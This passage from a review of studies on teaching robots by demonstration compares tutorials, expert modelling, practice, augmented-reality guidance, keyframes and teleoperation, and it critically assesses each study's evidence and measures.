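The tutorial caused problems of its own because it was designed as if the robot would recognize every command. When speech recognition failed, people often went on to the next step anyway and ended up pushing an arm that was still stiff or saving postures that the robot then lost. Only two of the ten people finished the tutorial.

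Folding the towel tested transfer, since it needed the same two-arm coordination as the third skill but in a new setting. Nine people succeeded after the video and seven with only the manual, which is weak evidence that the training carried over. The robot only repeated the saved postures with the objects in the same places, so the experiment tested whether people could operate the system, not whether a learning robot would get better data from them.

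Other instructional materials have made less difference. Orendt and colleagues compared brief spoken instructions with a graphical tutorial and found no effect on teaching success, according to Aliasghari and colleagues.

### Watching an expert or feeling the motion

Knowing the commands does not teach people to move a heavy arm smoothly. Sakr, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Training Human Teacher to Improve Robot Learning from Demonstration*, ran a pilot study of three ways to train that skill. As Aliasghari and colleagues describe it, some people practised and reviewed their own earlier demonstrations, some watched an expert teach the robot, and some held the gripper while the robot repeated an expert's motion. Everyone guided the arm to press buttons set in holes before and immediately after training. All three methods improved the demonstrations, and watching an expert reduced teaching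 time the most.

*Train to Train*, a summary of the project by Freeman, a co-author of the pilot, gives more encouraging results for holding the gripper. People who trained this way took shorter paths, and their motions were more like the expert's. Freeman compared motions using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses their timing until they line up as well as possible. The summary covers only nine novices in three groups, so one unusually skilled person could have decided the result.

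Practice alone also improved the demonstrations, so some of the other groups' gain probably came from handling the arm rather than from the expert. The measures in Freeman's summary also describe only the motion. A smoother, shorter path is likely to help a robot that copies it, but it can still tip the cup near the shelf every time.

### Practice without instruction

Aliasghari and colleagues tested practice over a longer period in their cleaning study. Each student had five sessions but almost no instruction in guiding the arm. On average, the students cleaned 78.5% of the target area in the first session, 89.7% in the third and 91.2% in the fifth, so most of the improvement came early. They also got faster and reported less effort.

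Individual students differed widely from the average. The researchers grouped them by their success at the two table-cleaning tasks. Nine did well from the start, fifteen improved, and four never did well, cleaning at most 67.5% in their best session. The students who improved began using both hands more and holding the robot's upper arm as well as its hand. None of the four weakest had ever programmed a robot, but neither had most of the others, so lack of programming experience explains little of the difference.

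They got one hint about how they were doing at the end of each session, when the robot cleaned a table using one of three prepared motions. The experimenter chose the motion to match the student's success. Practice may do less to correct mistakes that people cannot see, such as moving a joint close to its limit.

The material to clean changed between sessions, but the four tasks stayed the same. The study therefore shows that people get better at teaching familiar tasks. It did not test whether they would also be better at teaching a new one.

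### Showing people where the robot needs help

A person who guides the arm perfectly can still give the robot the wrong set of examples. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view of the room, to show novices where the next demonstration would help most. The 24 participants, whose average age was 24, taught a robot arm to move through a flat maze from anywhere in a starting area. They moved the arm with a joystick, so the results are weak evidence of how people handle an arm directly, but choosing starting points is much the same problem with hand guidance.

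After each demonstration, the software tested the robot from 56 starting points and scored each area by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log p.

Entropy normally measures uncertainty, and p is normally a probability. Here p is a weighted sum of three signs of failure: how far the robot ended from the goal, how much of its path hit obstacles, and how much of its path lay outside the workspace. Taken literally, the formula gives a score for a single value of p that is zero at p = 0, highest near p = 0.37 and zero again at p = 1, so an area with the worst possible failures could score the same as an area with none. The method worked in the experiment, perhaps because p rarely got that high.

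Participants first gave as many demonstrations as they thought the robot needed, and then saw which starting points it could handle. They then completed three training rounds, in which half saw a coloured map of the entropy and half saw only the worst point. In each round, they added demonstrations there until the robot succeeded from at least 90% of the starting points. Finally, they taught the same maze without guidance, then a reversed version with one starting point and an area of possible goals.

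The researchers measured efficiency as Sena and Howard had, as the share of cases covered per demonstration.

| | Coloured map | Worst point only |
|---|---|---|
| Median demonstrations before training | 6 | 7 |
| Median demonstrations after training, either maze | 4 | 4 |
| Gain in efficiency on the same maze | 140% | 164% |
| Gain in efficiency on the reversed maze | 146% | 198% |

The robot could handle a similar share of cases before and after training, so people mainly learned to get the same result with fewer demonstrations. Going from six demonstrations to four would raise efficiency by only 50% if that share stayed the same. The reported gains are much larger, possibly because a few people began with far too many demonstrations. One person went from 16 to four, which would raise efficiency by 300%.

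The gains on the reversed maze are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because the researchers measured them against people's first attempt at the original maze. The reversed maze had only 32 goal positions to cover, compared with 56 starting points, so an untrained person might also have needed fewer demonstrations. The study had no untrained group to check this or to show how much people would have improved through practice alone.

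The rule people learned was also quite specific. Before training, most spread their demonstrations over a grid, and afterwards they concentrated on the four corners. This suits both mazes because the area to cover was a rectangle each time, but it would be less useful for deciding which cups, tables and laptops a coffee-carrying robot needs to see.

Eight of the 24 participants thought they had done worse after training. Some had given up a strategy they trusted, and one who had gone from 16 demonstrations to four was not sure that four covered enough. At home, such a person might well go back to giving 16.

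Choosing better starting points does not make up for poor motions either. In a simulation, Sakr and colleagues chose starting points the same way for motions from a planning program and for motions one of the researchers demonstrated. Efficiency was 33.9% lower with the human motions.

### Saving postures instead of a whole motion

The interface can also keep some mistakes out of the recording. In Cakmak and Takayama's system, the robot stored only the arm postures that the person told it to save, called keyframes, and worked out the motion between them. If someone tips the cup halfway to the table and levels it before saving the next posture, the robot does not record the tilt.

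*Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012) compared keyframes with continuous recordings. The 34 participants, university students with no experience of robotics or machine learning, guided a humanoid robot's arm by hand. With each method, each participant taught one skill with a practical goal, such as putting a block through a hole, and one gesture, such as a salute.

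For the practical skills, 16 of the 34 people succeeded fully with a continuous recording, but only nine did with keyframes. People often forgot to save the postures that would take the arm around an obstacle. They had moved the arm around it themselves, so the detour may have seemed too obvious to save. Many noticed the problem only when the robot hit something, and then added the missing postures in another demonstration. The participants had also practised less before using keyframes, which may account for part of the difference in success.

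A robot's path between two saved postures can be surprising. Suppose the hand is 60 centimetres from the shoulder, and the person saves one posture 45 degrees to the left and another 45 degrees to the right. If the robot only turns the shoulder, the hand swings through an arc and stays 60 centimetres from the shoulder. A straight line between the same two points would pass only 42 centimetres from the shoulder, so a vase 55 centimetres away could be safe on one path and not on the other. In Cakmak and Takayama's study, one participant complained that the robot "took the quickest path to a pose" and hit the table.

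Keyframes also leave out timing. Akgun and colleagues set the arm to a constant average speed, and some participants tried to slow it down or stop it by saving many nearly identical postures.

Continuous recordings keep the route and the timing, but they also keep every wobble. Two animation experts rated the gestures from keyframes as closer to perfect, with median scores one point higher on a seven-point scale (p = 0.03). Ratings for emphasis and for how well the gestures communicated their intent did not differ significantly between the two methods. Keyframes therefore seem most useful when the route matters little, or when the person can check it afterwards.

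Twenty-two of the participants also edited keyframes one at a time. When they began with their own demonstration, ten succeeded, but four of them had not edited anything. When they began with a ready-made skill that narrowly failed, such as a touch that missed by a few centimetres, 14 succeeded. This looks promising, but everyone did the editing last, after more practice, and the ready-made skill was nearly right already.

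Akgun and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the person chooses what to record as they go, saying "go here" to save a posture, and "like this" and "that's it" to mark the start and end of a stretch to record in full. Someone could save a few postures on the way to the table and record only the careful lowering of the cup. Three people successfully used the hybrid to teach scooping and pouring in a pilot, but that is too few to show whether untrained teachers would know which parts to record.

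Keyframes create another problem for a robot that infers an objective. The person chose the saved postures, but the robot generated the path between them. If the robot treats the whole path as a demonstration, it may take its own shortcut past the laptop as evidence that the person doesn't mind the cup being there.

### Guiding the arm or controlling it remotely

*How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared how well robots learn from hand guidance and from teleoperation with a virtual-reality controller or a SpaceMouse. One person practised equally with all three interfaces, then gave 100 demonstrations of each task with each interface. The researchers trained a diffusion policy on each set of demonstrations and tested it 20 times, half of them in conditions unlike the demonstrations.

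Hand guidance produced the best policies for opening a drawer, by a wide margin, and for turning a glass upside down and moving it. It did worse than teleoperation on the third task, pressing a sanitiser pump, where replaying the recorded positions did not reproduce the person's force. The researchers corrected each movement by the error in the first replay. This let the robot press the pump, but it doubled the replay time and made the recorded actions jerky.

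The robot's hand also covered more of the space with teleoperation, so the policy learned from a wider variety of positions. With hand guidance, people's movements from similar positions were more consistent, except when pressing the pump. Variety and consistency can both help a policy learn.

Mixing the two methods may produce good policies with less physical effort. For the drawer and the glass, the researchers combined a small number of hand-guided demonstrations with a larger number from the virtual-reality controller. The best policies trained on mixed data did 20% better on average than policies trained on one kind. For the glass, 100 mixed demonstrations gave a success rate of 75%, compared with 70% for 100 hand-guided ones, a difference of one success in 20 attempts. The mixed set also took less physical effort to collect.

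Twelve computer science and engineering students also tried all three interfaces. They needed less practice with hand guidance and found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating, but more tiring. Most preferred it for controlling the arm in a specific task, but most chose teleoperation when asked how they would collect a large dataset. These preferences can be compatible, since someone teaching a robot one household task may give only five demonstrations, far fewer than a large dataset requires.

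The study provides little evidence about untrained teachers. One practised person supplied all the training data for the policies, and six of the twelve students called themselves experts. Li and colleagues left the other six out of the data-quality analysis because their demonstrations were too noisy and varied too much. The comparison of what each interface records therefore excludes the people most likely to teach a robot at home. The replay comparison by Vanc and colleagues included less experienced people and found no clear winner.

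People may not notice when an interface makes them better teachers. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2023), people taught a robot to play cup-and-ball by judging its attempts instead of guiding its arm. The robot learned faster when people chose the better of two attempts than when they gave each attempt a star rating, but they did not rate the comparison system more highly. A follow-up study traced the difference in learning speed to how well people gave each kind of feedback.

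### Better teaching or more obedient teaching?

Training can also make people demonstrate what the instructor wants instead of what they want themselves. Suppose someone wants a robot to carry their coffee 40 centimetres from their laptop. Before training, their demonstrations average 40 centimetres with a standard deviation of 15. After they watch an expert carry the cup at 20 centimetres, their demonstrations average 20 with a standard deviation of 5.

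With four demonstrations, the standard error of the average falls from 7.5 centimetres to 2.5. This person is now a better teacher by most measures of consistency, but the robot learns the wrong distance with more confidence. A robot that infers β would probably make the same mistake, because steadier demonstrations look like they come from someone who knows exactly what they want.

Some ways of measuring training would hide this problem. Freeman counted similarity to an expert's motion as success, which is reasonable for pressing a button in a hole but would penalise a person who prefers a wider path around the laptop. Starting from somebody else's skill could have a similar effect. Akgun and colleagues observed that people who edited keyframes stayed close to the demonstration they started with. If the ready-made skill passes close to the laptop, a person may fix the part that fails and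 leave the rest.

Other guidance seems unlikely to suppress preferences. Telling people to start from the four corners of an area affects which cases the robot sees, but they can still carry the cup however they like. The students in the cleaning study who taught themselves to hold the upper arm were solving a mechanical problem.

Some direct evidence also suggests that personal differences survive training. Cakmak and Takayama found that people programmed the robot to fold towels in different ways. Some had it grasp the towel by the edge and others by the middle, and some used the edge of the table to lay the towel out. These differences may have remained because the video showed people how to use the robot but not how to fold a towel. However, the researchers did not report whether people who watched the video varied less than the others. They also did not ask people beforehand how they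 liked their towels folded, so the results could not show whether anyone gave up a preference to suit the robot.
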